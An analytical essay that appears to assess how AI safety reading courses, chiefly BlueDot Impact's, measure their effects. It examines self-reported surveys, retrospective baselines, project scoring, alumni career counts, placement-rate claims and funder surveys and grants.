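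The rise is probably not due to chance. The organizers published how much the before and after answers varied, but not how much the individual changes varied. Even if each person's two answers were unrelated, the margin of error on the average change would be about 7 points either way. The two answers are probably closely related, which makes the margin smaller. Non-response is a bigger concern, because only half of the participants filled in the form. If the other half did not change their plans at all, the average for all participants rose by about 5 points.

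Any fall in a participant's probability also lowers the average, even if the course helped that person. One participant had toyed with the idea of AI safety work for five years and became more certain that it was not for them. That was useful to learn from a free course, and Woodside made the same point about the ML Safety Scholars who lost interest in research. Another participant, in 2021, already intended to quit a job to spend more time on AI safety, and found that the weekly sessions made it easier to start planning. The course helped, but that person's probability may hardly have changed.

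### Before-values from memory

The organizers asked for both values after the course because people have a reason to exaggerate their interest when they apply. If the same people had written 70% on their application forms, comparing that with 68.0% would suggest that the course had slightly reduced their interest.

A "before" value that participants supply from memory is called a retrospective baseline. Researchers in other fields mostly use one for a different reason. A course can change the standard people rate themselves against, an effect called *response-shift bias*. Suppose someone who has read a few articles about AI alignment rates their knowledge at 6 out of 10. After the course they rate it at 5, because they have discovered how much there is to know, and they now think they should have started at 2. The conventional comparison shows a loss of one point (5 − 6), and the retrospective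 one shows a gain of three (5 − 2).

Nimon and Allen (2007), in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest*, trace the idea to an Air Force communication workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. Howard and colleagues evaluated the workshop in the 1970s and found that participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards. In interviews, participants said the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been before. Howard's team then repeated the study with two groups. One group rated itself before and after the workshop and reported no change. The other gave both ratings afterwards, and 71% of that group reported becoming less dogmatic.

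This alone doesn't show which group was right, since both relied on self-report. A later study in the same series is more convincing. Students on a semester-long course in helping skills held half-hour interviews with volunteer clients before and after the course, and judges rated the interviews. The judges' ratings and the retrospective comparison both showed an improvement, but the conventional comparison did not. On average, the students could also recall their original ratings almost exactly, so they had changed their minds about their earlier skill rather than forgotten how they first rated it.

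Retrospective baselines can also show a gain where there was none. *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results* (Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach, 2014) cites a trial in which students retrospectively reported considerable improvement after a course that had not worked. People expect a course to teach them something, so they may infer that they knew less before it. After weeks of effort, they may also want to believe the course was worthwhile. Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest* adds that participants may report learning to make the organizers look good. That risk seems considerable on a free course whose staff are friendly, committed and able to introduce participants to employers.

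Schiekirka and colleagues also measured how much the choice of baseline matters and found a small difference. They asked 83 medical students to rate themselves on 33 statements, such as knowing the five main risk factors for coronary artery disease, before and after a six-week module. At the end, the students also rated their starting level from memory. The researchers expressed each improvement as a percentage of the largest improvement possible. The average was 58.9% with the original baseline and 62.2% with the remembered one.

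The largest shifts were for high blood pressure and influenza, where students remembered their starting level as about one point worse, on a six-point scale, than they had rated it at the time. They had presumably felt that they already knew something about these topics. Newcomers to AI safety may feel the same about topics they have followed in the news. The remembered and original ratings would probably agree for a narrow statement about an unfamiliar method.

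It is sensible to collect both self-ratings at the start of a course and retrospective ratings at the end. *Back to the future* (2020) treats response shift as real but not universal, and several of the researchers Nimon and Allen review want to keep the conventional baseline, since without it nobody can tell whether a shift occurred. However, rating themselves at the start can affect how people answer later. Sprangers and Hoogstraten (1989), in *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs*, found this among 37 hospital employees on a communication course. A large reading course could get around this by asking only a random half of its participants for the early rating.

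The layout of the form seems to matter less. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011), in *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data*, got the most consistent results from separate "now" and "then" surveys, whereas the Cambridge organizers put both questions in one survey. But when Schiekirka and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of two layouts, the average improvement was 66.0% with separate lists and 67.4% with a combined list.

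Response shift is a weaker argument for a retrospective baseline on the career question than on questions about knowledge. A probability of 60% means the same thing before and after a course, although a participant's idea of what an AI safety career involves may change. Organizers could address the remaining concern, exaggeration, more simply by asking the question after offering places but before the first session, and promising that the answer will not affect anything. Applicants would then have much less reason to inflate their estimates, and nobody would need to remember their earlier estimate two months later.

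The 2021 organizers also asked facilitators how many people in their group were at least 80% likely to pursue an AI safety career. The average was 1.5 in groups of about five, or roughly 30%. This is close to what the participants' own answers imply. If those answers followed a bell curve with the published average and spread, about 30% would be above 80%. But only 15 of the 28 facilitators answered, and they had to rely largely on what participants told them. The figure also measures commitment only at the end of the course, and some participants may have been just as committed when they applied.

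### Concern about AI risk

The 2021 form asked whether participants' view of the risks from AI had changed. Of those who answered, 42% were more concerned, 49% reported no change, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure. People who became more concerned mentioned how many ways things could go wrong, the lack of concrete paths to safety, and how few people were working on the problem. Those who became less concerned generally felt they understood the subject better, but had also noticed how much researchers disagree.

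Of the 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important.

These answers are reasonable evidence that the courses persuade people, which matters if the aim is to motivate them, but poor evidence that participants now judge the risk better. People who are worried about AI chose most of the readings, so we would expect opinion to move this way whether or not the arguments are sound. Woodside later thought that the programme should have included more counterarguments. In *Thread*, Clifford asked people who had taken the Cambridge-founded alignment course for their reflections. One had hoped for more on whether AI is an existential risk at all, and said the course "didn't change my mind much" because it covered little of that.

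Another person in that discussion had become much more motivated to work on AI during the course, mainly because it made the problem more concrete, but found it hard to separate the course's effect from that of recent events. Someone who takes a two-month course while AI is in the news every day often won't know what changed their mind, so a more carefully worded question wouldn't help.

### Self-assessed and tested knowledge

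Participants in 2021 probably learned something, since they rated the novelty of the readings at 6.89 out of 10 on average. They also often said they were still confused about inner and outer alignment, a distinction between two ways an AI system can end up with the wrong goal. This is fairly believable, because it makes neither the participants nor the organizers look good.

*Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann et al., 2010) combined the results of earlier studies from education and workplace training. On average, people's assessments of their own knowledge had a correlation of 0.34 with what they had learned, as measured by tests, and 0.59 with their motivation. A person's report of having learned a lot is therefore better evidence that they feel motivated than that they would do well on a test. Practice and feedback on self-assessment strengthened the correlation with learning, but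 it remained weaker than the correlation with motivation.

Other meta-analyses report similar or somewhat stronger correlations. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* reports a correlation of 0.466 across 67 studies and more than 68,500 people. Language learners may find self-assessment easier than most people do, because they notice when they can't follow a conversation. *How smart do you think you are* reports a correlation of 0.33 for general cognitive ability, although judging your own intelligence is a different task from judging what you recently learned.

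| What people assessed in themselves | Correlation with test results | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from education or training | 0.34 | 12% |
| Language performance | 0.47 | 22% |
| Cognitive ability | 0.33 | 11% |

These correlations concern differences between people, whereas an organizer usually wants to know how much a whole group learned. If every participant overrated themselves by exactly two points, their ratings would have a correlation of 1 with a perfect test, but the group average would still be two points too high. Individual errors can also cancel out, leaving an accurate group average even when the correlation is low. Schiekirka and colleagues had earlier checked their questionnaire against objective measures and found that it gave valid results only for group averages. A reading course that has to rely on self-report would do well to copy that approach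 and ask whether participants can explain a particular technique, rather than how much they learned overall.

University courses on AI safety also rely on self-report. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course of lectures, guest talks and group discussions at a Japanese science and engineering university. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen evaluated it with an anonymous survey at the end, which 19 of the 35 students answered. Students rated how far they had achieved three aims: understanding the basics of machine learning, knowing the range of its applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety.

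On each of the three questions, 16 students chose one of the top two answers, one was neutral, and two chose "not at all achieved". Sixteen also said they were satisfied with the course. Tan and colleagues took the similar results for machine learning and safety as a sign that teaching the two together had helped. Students may also have formed one overall impression of the course and used it to answer every question, as we would expect from Sitzmann and colleagues' findings.

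Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may be overrepresented and that the survey cannot show what caused any gains. They did not quiz students before and after the course, and nobody scored the final reports blind, but they plan to add both checks. One of the seven groups turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. This is stronger evidence of skill than any of the survey answers, but only for that group.

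### Skill and project work

BlueDot Impact tried to go beyond participants' own reports when it reviewed its June 2024 alignment course. Staff interviewed many participants, spoke to facilitators and looked at projects. They then judged motivation, skills and context (knowledge of the field) separately, and described these judgments as subjective.

| Aim | Main evidence | Staff verdict |
|---|---|---|
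| Motivation | interviews, facilitators, projects, early next steps | okay, not excellent |
| Critical thinking | facilitators' comments, interviews | discussions help somewhat |
| Written communication | projects | slightly better than in March |
| Research taste | projects | mostly from "poor" to "okay" |
| Context | interviews, exercises, discussions, projects | participants learn it very well |

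The conclusion about context has the most support. In interviews, most participants could recall the gist of the main techniques, and their exercises and projects showed the same knowledge. But participants marked the comprehension exercises themselves, and recalling the gist of a technique is a fairly weak test. On motivation, participants commonly failed to grasp how serious catastrophic risks could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety the staff thought most worth working on. Staff had tried to correct this by steering people's projects, but didn't think they had done enough.

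Research taste is the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. BlueDot Impact found that most participants had improved at this, but few had become good at it. This result is believable, partly because it is modest. Hiring managers had told the organization that newcomers to AI safety often lack research taste, critical thinking and clear writing, so a course that mainly improves knowledge doesn't teach much of what newcomers need. Staff considered admitting only people who already had these skills, but few applicants had them.

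The projects are the best evidence of skill that the course collected. BlueDot Impact recruited judges for this round and screened them by having them assess a project and write feedback on it. The judges then scored submissions against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. An outside judge with a rubric can assess a participant's work better than the participant can.

Still, a project score describes finished work, and the course collected nothing comparable at the start. Some participants could probably have written a good project on day one. Half of the participants submitted no project, so their skills went unmeasured. Staff also thought the new proposal template had helped research taste quite a lot, but it may have improved the projects without making participants better at choosing ideas on their own. BlueDot Impact did not report how often two judges agreed about the same project,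 so the reliability of the scores is also unknown.

### A before-and-after critique

A reading course could measure one of its central skills directly by asking participants to criticize a paper they have not seen. ML Safety Scholars came fairly close to this in 2022, when its students summarized research papers and gave a non-trivial strength and weakness of each, and teaching assistants graded the work. Students also mostly did well on a final exam. But Woodside reported no results from before the programme, and nearly half of the graduates had already taken an online machine learning course, so the exam scores can't be used to measure how much they learned from the programme.

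Reading groups in other fields have also relied on self-reports when they could have measured skill directly. In *Eight years’ experience with a Medical Education Journal Club in Mexico*, the organizers used a questionnaire with a retrospective baseline to find out whether members had become better at appraising research. They could have scored the critiques members were already making of papers.

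Before the first session, participants could take a 45-minute test in which they read a short paper and write down its main claim, the best evidence for it, its most serious weakness and an experiment that would help settle whether the claim is true. They would repeat the test after the last session with a different paper. Half of them would start with paper A and the other half with paper B, so that any difference in difficulty between the papers cancels out. Organizers would need to choose papers that are not on the syllabus and that few applicants are likely to have read.

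Scoring has to wait until both sets of critiques are in, those written before the course and those written after. Staff then remove names and dates, shuffle the critiques, and send each one to two judges, who don't know which set it came from. If the judges often disagree, the rubric needs revising before anyone draws conclusions from the scores.

Suppose critiques are marked out of 20 and individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 points. Having about 50 people take both tests would then give an 80% chance of detecting a moderate average gain of 2 points. Two judges spending ten minutes each on every critique would need about 33 hours in total, which an organization that already hires people to score projects could afford.

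Participants would have to write the critiques on a supervised call to prevent cheating. Staff on ML Safety Scholars suspected 19 students of plagiarism. A course without a stipend gives people less reason to cheat, but a chatbot can now write a competent critique in seconds, and someone busy in the final week may be tempted to use one. Organizers should also report how many people took only the first test, since those who left early may have been learning least. Some of the gain would come from having done the task once before, and a practice critique at the start would reduce that effect.

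No AI safety reading course appears to have published a test like this. The Cambridge organizers' ideas for improving the 2021 course included some way of evaluating people's understanding of different concepts. BlueDot Impact's comprehension exercises come closest, but there was no matching set from before the course.

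## Career counts from alumni follow-up

Participants who filled in the 2021 form put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average. The organizers don't appear to have checked later how many did. About two years after the next round, the 2022 alignment course, BlueDot Impact looked up what participants were doing, and it published the result in 2024. This appears to be the only career count from an AI safety reading course published with an explanation of how staff did the counting.

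The organizers had received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Their application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. Staff judged from the answers that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 they sent alumni a survey about what they had done since the course. They also looked each person up online, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They concluded that 123 people were working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start.

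Staff then compared these outcomes with the plans people had given when they applied.

| Status of the 342 people offered places | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when they applied | 18 | 5% |
| Wanted such work when they applied, doing it by 2024 | 85 | 25% |
| Had no such plan when they applied, doing it by 2024 | 20 | 6% |
| Not found working on AI safety in 2024 | 219 | 64% |

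BlueDot Impact believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. It makes a weaker claim about the 85, who said in their survey answers that the course had helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

BlueDot Impact estimated in *Startup studio*, a later post recruiting founders, that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety. The 123 would be about 6% of them, a large share for a single round of a part-time course.

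### Checking the report against itself

The report gives 123 of 342 as 37%, but it is 36%, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. Staff may have left 6 to 13 people out of the total, which would give 37%, or they may have rounded incorrectly.

The choice of denominator matters more. BlueDot Impact divided by the number of offers, yet its conclusion refers to "123 graduates". Counting everyone with an offer is stricter, but with almost no attendance records, the organizers could not have known who graduated. If attendance was similar to the 71% of summer 2021, around 100 of the 342 people with offers missed a good part of the course or never came. Some of them may be among the 123, which would mean crediting the course with the careers of people who barely took it.

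The base is also uncertain. BlueDot Impact lists 400 participants for its first course of 2022, which is more than the number of offers. The 400 may include facilitators or refer to a different round. With a base of 400, the 123 would be 31%.

The report's main text credits the course with "most of" the 20 people who had no plan to work on AI safety, but its conclusion credits the course with all 20. "Most" could mean as few as 11, so the figure in the conclusion may be nearly twice the one in the main text.

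BlueDot Impact says that these 20 people had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, but some of them had not done any career planning, and all of them had applied for a course on AI alignment. A student who was vague about their career plans in January 2022 may well have had AI safety in mind, and is a much weaker example of changed career plans than someone who had firmly intended to become a lawyer. The report doesn't give the number of people in each group.

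Subtracting 18 from 123 to get 105 newcomers works only if all 18 were still in the field two years later. If three of them had left, the 123 would include 108 newcomers. The 85 and the 20 add up to 105, so either nobody left or staff calculated the size of one group by subtraction.

Finally, BlueDot Impact doesn't say how many alumni answered the survey. This affects the total of 123 less than it would if the survey were the only source, because staff also looked up alumni who didn't respond. It is a bigger problem for the judgement about the 20. If, for example, only eight of them replied, staff would have had to judge the other 12 by comparing an old plan with a current job, which can show that someone changed direction but not why.

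### The cost per person

BlueDot Impact puts the cost of the 2022 course at roughly £440 per student but gives no breakdown. If "student" means each of the 342 people offered a place, the whole course cost about £150,000. Admissions and logistics took around four months of staff time, which would cost much less than that, so the total presumably includes other expenses, such as facilitators.

| People credited to the course | Number | Cost per person | What the figure assumes |
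|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | £1,430 | none of them would have entered by 2024 without the course |
| Everyone with no earlier plan | 20 | £7,500 | all of the 20 entered because of the course, and the other 85 gained nothing |
| Barely "most" of that group | 11 | £13,700 | nine of the 20 would have entered anyway, and the other 85 gained nothing |

The £1,430 figure is surely too low because it counts 85 people who were already planning to enter the field, and we can't tell from their survey answers how many would have done so without the course. The £7,500 figure may be too high because it leaves out the value of helping those people start sooner. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field three months early, it added about 21 years of work, roughly what the other 20 people would do in their first year.

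All three figures leave out the participants' own time and whatever other organizations later spent on them. If someone takes a reading course and then a paid fellowship, both programmes can count that person's career in full. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research surveyed alumni of the camp, which puts people into small teams that carry out a research project with a mentor. The alumni listed AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot Impact's own teaching brand, among the projects they had gone on to do with people from the camp, so the camp could claim some credit for BlueDot Impact's alumni too.

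Arb Research estimated that the camp turned 5–10% of its participants into AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. BlueDot Impact's 20 people are a similar share, 6% of those offered places, but Arb looked for people who had begun to publish research, while BlueDot Impact counted anyone doing roughly full-time work.

### Errors in searching for people online

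Several universities have tracked their graduates through public profiles, with more careful methods than the 2022 study describes. *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* trained students to search Google first, using the graduate's name, degree and field, and then Google Scholar to see where the person had published. According to *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting*, they identified jobs for about 85% of 10,886 people. In *From goal to outcome*, a study of biomedical PhD graduates, two colleagues also searched when one searcher could not find someone, and the team found outcomes for 95%.

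BlueDot Impact had an advantage over these projects because its applicants had already supplied a CV or a LinkedIn profile, but it doesn't report how many people it failed to find. At Toronto's rate, about 51 of the 342 would be missing, and the true share working on AI safety could be from 36%, if none of the missing people were, to 51%, if all of them were. The lower end is more likely because AI safety researchers, except those who went into national security, tend to have blogs and personal websites that make them easier to find than most people.

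A loose definition of AI safety work can easily make the count too high, even though missing profiles make it too low. BlueDot Impact's staff looked for work "motivated" by AI safety, but a LinkedIn profile rarely states a person's motives, and the report has no rules for unclear cases. For example, an engineer at Anthropic may spend the day making a model better at writing code, and a civil servant may handle AI along with telecoms and data protection. By 2024, BlueDot Impact was also hiring half-time to full-time facilitators, and an alumnus in that job would presumably count as working on AI safety.

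Arb's assessment shows how much the counting rules can matter. Arb looked up 101 people from three of the camps and found that 21 (20.8%) had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, excluding the camp project and any follow-on work. It then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction. Arb published both figures and explained why it preferred the lower one. Publications are a poor measure for people in policy or operations, but another researcher could repeat the count.

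The people doing the coding can also push the total up. Someone who had helped run the course wrote BlueDot Impact's report, and the organization stood to gain from a high number. Even an honest coder who hopes for a high number will tend to read an ambiguous profile as a yes. If the true total was 110, coders would only have to misjudge 13 of the other 232 people, or about one in 18, to reach 123. If five of those 13 had no earlier plan to work on AI safety, the true count of people without such a plan would be 15 rather than 20.

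Errors of that size are quite possible. *An institutional analysis of graduate outcomes reveals a contemporary workforce footprint*, a study of biomedical master's graduates at Georgetown University, compared its coders' job classifications with those some of the graduates had given their own jobs, and the two agreed about 85% of the time. The coders had to choose among many kinds of employer and job, which is harder than deciding yes or no, but "AI safety" is a vaguer category than most.

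The usual remedy is to have two people code each profile separately and report how often they agree. Stayart, Brandt and colleagues did this for PhD graduates in *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes* (2020). BlueDot Impact could also mix in profiles of people who never took the course, so that the coders don't know which profiles belong to alumni. Even an outside evaluator needs such a check, because it may have ties to the program. AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned Arb's assessment, and one of Arb's co-founders is a former participant whom the assessment presents as a typical researcher produced by the camp.

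BlueDot Impact also used different evidence for the two counts. It took the 18 at the start from application forms and the 123 at the end from a survey and a wide online search. Part of the rise could therefore come from the more thorough search at the end. This effect is probably small, because applicants had good reason to mention AI safety work on the form. Staff could remove most of it by using the job dates on LinkedIn profiles to record what each person was doing in January 2022 and January 2024.

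Those dates would also show job changes that a count on a single day misses. The 123 includes someone whose fellowship happened to be running in January 2024, even if they left in March, but not someone who spent most of 2023 on an AI safety fellowship and then returned to software engineering. *From goal to outcome* recorded an approximate start date for every job, so it could calculate how long people stayed in each. This matters a lot to a funder because, at £7,500 per person, a year of work costs £7,500 if people leave after one year and £1,500 if they stay for five.

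### The claim that 25% of graduates land impactful roles

BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months. In 2026, critics objected that it doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain its method. It also doesn't say which courses the graduates took or what they had to do to graduate. BlueDot Impact doesn't appear to have replied in public, and no title in its blog archive or its sitemap for 2026 suggests a study of alumni careers.

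The simplest reading of the claim, that a quarter of alumni work full-time on making AI go well, is hard to believe. A quarter of the 10,000 alumni that BlueDot Impact reports would be 2,500 people. In October 2026, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, put the total number of people doing such work at two to three thousand. Alumni would then make up most or all of the field, even though many people entered it before the courses existed.

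The claim could still be true on a narrower or looser reading. Some alumni took biosecurity courses and would have jobs outside AI. Others finished less than six months ago, so BlueDot Impact can't yet know whether they belong in the 25%. "Graduates" may mean only people who earned a certificate. And an impactful role might be an internship, a part-time post or a three-month fellowship, which an estimate of full-time workers might not include. Each of these choices would be reasonable, but an applicant can't tell from the homepage which ones BlueDot Impact made.

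The word "land" is also unclear, though it suggests a new role. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact wrote that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates (20%) "now work in high-impact jobs", which would include anyone who already had such a job before the course. A civil servant who takes the governance course and moves to an AI team in the same department might count as having landed a role, as working in a high-impact job, as both or as neither.

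The advertisement named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute among the employers. BlueDot Impact later said that hundreds of graduates were working at those three organizations. Jobs there are hard to get, so these hires are some evidence of the alumni's ability. They are weaker evidence that the alumni work on safety, because most people at an AI company work on other things.

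The 25% figure has also stayed the same while the number of alumni has grown. In March 2026, BlueDot Impact's homepage showed it next to a total of more than 6,000 alumni. By November the total was above 10,000. The rate may have held steady, or nobody may have recalculated it. Older totals are also uncertain. BlueDot Impact's review of 2023 reported more than 2,000 graduates since 2022, but the annual figures on its "About us" page add up to 1,300 by the end of 2023. The page may leave out other courses from 2022.

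BlueDot Impact also offers alumni and others grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their jobs and move into the field, and has awarded $12.6 million in grants of all kinds. A person living on one of these career grants may well be doing impactful work, but BlueDot Impact has paid for the outcome it is counting and spent far more than £440 on that person. Applying the 2022 cost figures to today's programme would require knowing how many of the 25% received a grant.

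The 25% is not directly comparable with the 2022 result, in which 31% of people offered a place had newly entered the field after about two years. The 2022 figure is the share of people offered a place on a single course who moved into full-time AI safety work, while the 25% is a share of graduates from several courses and the roles it includes are undefined. Admissions have also changed. BlueDot Impact accepted 76% of applicants in 2022, but in April 2026 it reported rejecting about 75% of applicants to its governance course, saying it wanted people with a good chance of ending up in the institutions that govern AI. That selection alone should raise the placement rate.

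### How colleges and job-training charities report outcomes

American colleges faced the same problem of unexplained placement rates and agreed on common rules. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) sets standards for surveys of what graduates do after their degree. According to *Montana Tech's Outcomes Survey Terminology and National Standards*, colleges that follow these standards now report a "career outcomes rate" instead of a "placement rate". They also report a *knowledge rate*, the percentage of the graduating class whose destination is known, as defined in NACE's *Timeline for Class of 2023 First-Destination Survey*.

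A knowledge rate differs from a response rate because a college can learn what a graduate is doing without a completed survey. NACE's *First-Destination Standards/Protocols* allow colleges to use information from employers, parents and teaching staff. NACE's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets a target knowledge rate of 65% and advises colleges to treat a LinkedIn profile as a lead, then contact the graduate to confirm the job. BlueDot Impact could have confirmed jobs in 2024 by sending each of the 123 people a one-line email.

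The knowledge rate would make the 25% claim much easier to judge. Suppose 1,000 people complete a course and staff find out what 600 of them are doing six months later, a knowledge rate of 60%. If 150 of those 600 have an impactful role, an organizer could report 25% (150 of 600) or 15% (150 of 1,000). The true rate could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 400 have such a role, to 55%, if all of them do. Readers could work out this range if the knowledge rate were printed next to the 25% result.

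Only 24 of 249 former participants answered the AI Safety Camp survey, and four of them (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the other 225, the rate among all 249 is 1.6%. Because of this uncertainty, Arb put more weight on the 101 people it had looked up itself.

Generation, a charity that trains people for jobs in 17 countries, recently changed which graduates it counts when calculating its job placement rates. *Why our job placement numbers just went down a bit on purpose* explains that Generation now excludes only graduates it has never managed to reach since they left. This change alone lowered the placement rate from roughly 81% to 77% at 180 days, and from 73% to 70% at 90 days. Generation published the old and new figures together, so readers could see how much the earlier exclusions had raised the rates.

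BlueDot Impact's six-month window matches normal practice. NACE asks colleges to finish their summaries within six months of graduation, though it also encourages longer studies. For AI safety, six months is probably too early for the only follow-up, since many people need a fellowship or further study before they can get a job in the field. The Georgetown study recorded outcomes at six months and again at two years, a schedule that would suit a reading course well.

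Surveys become less useful over time because fewer graduates reply. Generation gets answers from more than 93% of graduates in the first year, 73% after one to two years and about 55% after two to five. Online searches seem to work better over long periods. Toronto found about 85% of its graduates, some of whom had left 16 years earlier. A reading course could therefore survey people at six months, when most will still reply, and rely more on searches after that. Two coders, each spending 15 minutes per person, could repeat the search for the 342 people from 2022 in about 170 combined hours and find out how many of the 123 are still in the field.

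## What funders' surveys and grant reviews show

A career count measures how many of the people who took a course now work in the field. BlueDot Impact's main funder instead surveyed people who already did the work it cared about, or seemed likely to, and asked what had helped them get there. This allows a reading course to be compared with other influences on a career, such as books, friends and fellowships. But the survey's percentages are easy to mistake for placement rates, which are the share of course participants who go on to work in the field.

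Suppose 1,000 people work in a field. A large online course has taught 10,000 people, and 300 of them now work in the field. They make up 30% of the field but only 3% of the course's students. A small, selective course has taught 100 people, and 30 of them work in the field. They make up only 3% of the field but 30% of the course's students.

Neither percentage measures the effect of a course. If 280 of the 300 would have entered the field anyway, the large course added 20 people. If five of the 30 would have, the small course added 25.

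A survey of people working in the field also leaves out anyone a course put off. A participant who finds the discussions tedious and returns to accounting will never get the questionnaire, so most programmes will look harmless even if they drive some people away.

### How the 2020 survey worked

In 2020, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people working on risks to humanity's long-term future. Rose (2021) published the results in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*. The survey doesn't cover the Cambridge course, which did not open to applicants until 2021, but the funder used a similar survey in 2023.

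Rose and a colleague, Claire Zabel, invited 242 people, and 217 (90%) answered, far above the 49% response rate for the Cambridge course's form. Each respondent received $200 for a form that probably took about three hours. But the sample was narrow, because advisers nominated people whose careers they thought especially valuable. Some of those advisers worked at organizations the survey asked about. As a guide, Open Philanthropy told advisers to nominate someone if they would rather keep that person in the field than have $150,000 donated to their second-favourite organization.

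Respondents first answered open questions, listing whatever had increased their expected positive impact compared with people of similar ability and background and picking the four most important items. They then saw a list of 34 organizations, written works and discussion groups, and rated how each had affected them. Open Philanthropy gave one point for "slightly helped", three for "helped" and ten for "helped a lot", with matching negative points for hindrance.

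The choice of scale can decide which programme scores higher. Suppose a reading course helped 30 people slightly and a fellowship helped four people a lot. If slight help is worth one point and a lot of help is worth 10, the fellowship scores 40 and the reading course 30. If the three answers were worth one, two and three points, the fellowship would score 12 and the reading course would still score 30.

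Showing people a list also changed their answers. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when it was on the list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of influences themselves. Respondents knew who was running the survey, and their answers were not anonymous to the funder. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one organization or work among their top influences, then preferring a different one after seeing the list. He recommended giving equal weight to four ways of scoring the answers, since none was clearly best.

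Some results also depended on how much the funder valued each respondent's career. Its advisers gave each respondent a weight, so that one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50. People who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher weights, which would put a new course at a disadvantage. On average, respondents had first heard about these ideas in 2015, and Rose estimated that newcomers often took two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them, a delay that would also disadvantage a new course.

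### Where reading courses placed in 2023

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) appears to contain the only results the funder has published from the 2023 survey. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds BlueDot Impact and other programmes to bring people into the field. The survey covered 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations and some promising people early in their careers. The table shows how many respondents named each influence among their top four when they were not given a list to choose from.

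| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's technical bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS, a mentored research fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

AGI Safety Fundamentals was the earlier name of BlueDot Impact's alignment course. Five people is a small number, but the survey came only two years after the course opened to the public. Bergal says the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and the alignment rounds of 2021 and 2022 offered places to only about 510 people.

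The published results also don't show how many of the 329 had taken the course. If 20 had, a quarter of them put it in their top four, which would be impressive, but if 100 had, only 5% did. Either way, a course that modestly influenced many people would hardly show up in the results, because the question counted only the largest influences.

Survey respondents probably credited university groups with some of the influence of reading courses. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, told Bergal that he got into AI safety at Harvard, where he joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by the student AI safety team. He made most of his close friends there. When asked what had mattered most, he credited the student team and the people in it. If he had answered the survey that way, his answer would have counted towards "university groups", even though he met them through the reading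 group.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course but left it off his list of seven important influences, which did include an online reading group that MATS ran. Bergal says she cherry-picked these examples to some extent, so they can't show how common such answers are. But they show why five is a poor estimate of how many respondents a reading course had influenced.

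More broadly, Bergal found that 60% of respondents put at least one programme or organization her team funded in their top four. She takes the survey and her interviews as evidence that deliberate efforts to recruit people can change careers. That seems right for at least some of them, but the 60% is weak evidence of how much the programmes added. The team found some respondents through the organizations it funds, and people who knew who was running the survey may have had those organizations in mind. When one funder supports many of the programmes that newcomers pass through, many people will also name one of them even if they would have entered the field anyway. Bergal acknowledges the problems with the sample and says her team tries to correct for some of them when it uses the data, but the corrected figures are not public.

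### What the grant pages say

Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to BlueDot Impact between 2022 and 2025.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | general support, under work to grow the effective altruism community |
| June 2023 | $388,890 | general support for courses that help people increase the impact of their careers |
| July 2023 | $1,542,364 | the same |
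| August 2024 | $4,977,548 over two years | the same |
| 2025 | $25,649,888 over three years | general support to build the workforce for "transformative AI" |

General support means that BlueDot Impact can spend the money as it sees fit. The pages give no reasons for the grants beyond these descriptions. For the 2022 grant, the foundation Good Ventures lists only the amount and the area of work. Its July 2023 page adds one sentence about the courses. Its announcement of the 2025 grant, by far the largest, is three sentences long and includes no completion rate, career count or estimate of what the earlier grants achieved.

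Open Philanthropy (2024) announced a grant of nearly $5 million in August 2024, but a later Open Philanthropy list gives $2,468,511 for what appears to be the same grant. Depending on which figure is right, the five grants total $34.6 million or $32.1 million. When BlueDot advertised for founders in late 2025, it said it had raised $34 million since 2022, so nearly all its money up to then came through this one funder.

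Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears not to have published an evaluation of BlueDot Impact's courses. Other donors can see that it kept renewing its support and gave much more, but not why. It may have been impressed by the courses, or it may have put more weight on BlueDot's staff, introductions to employers or plans for new organizations.

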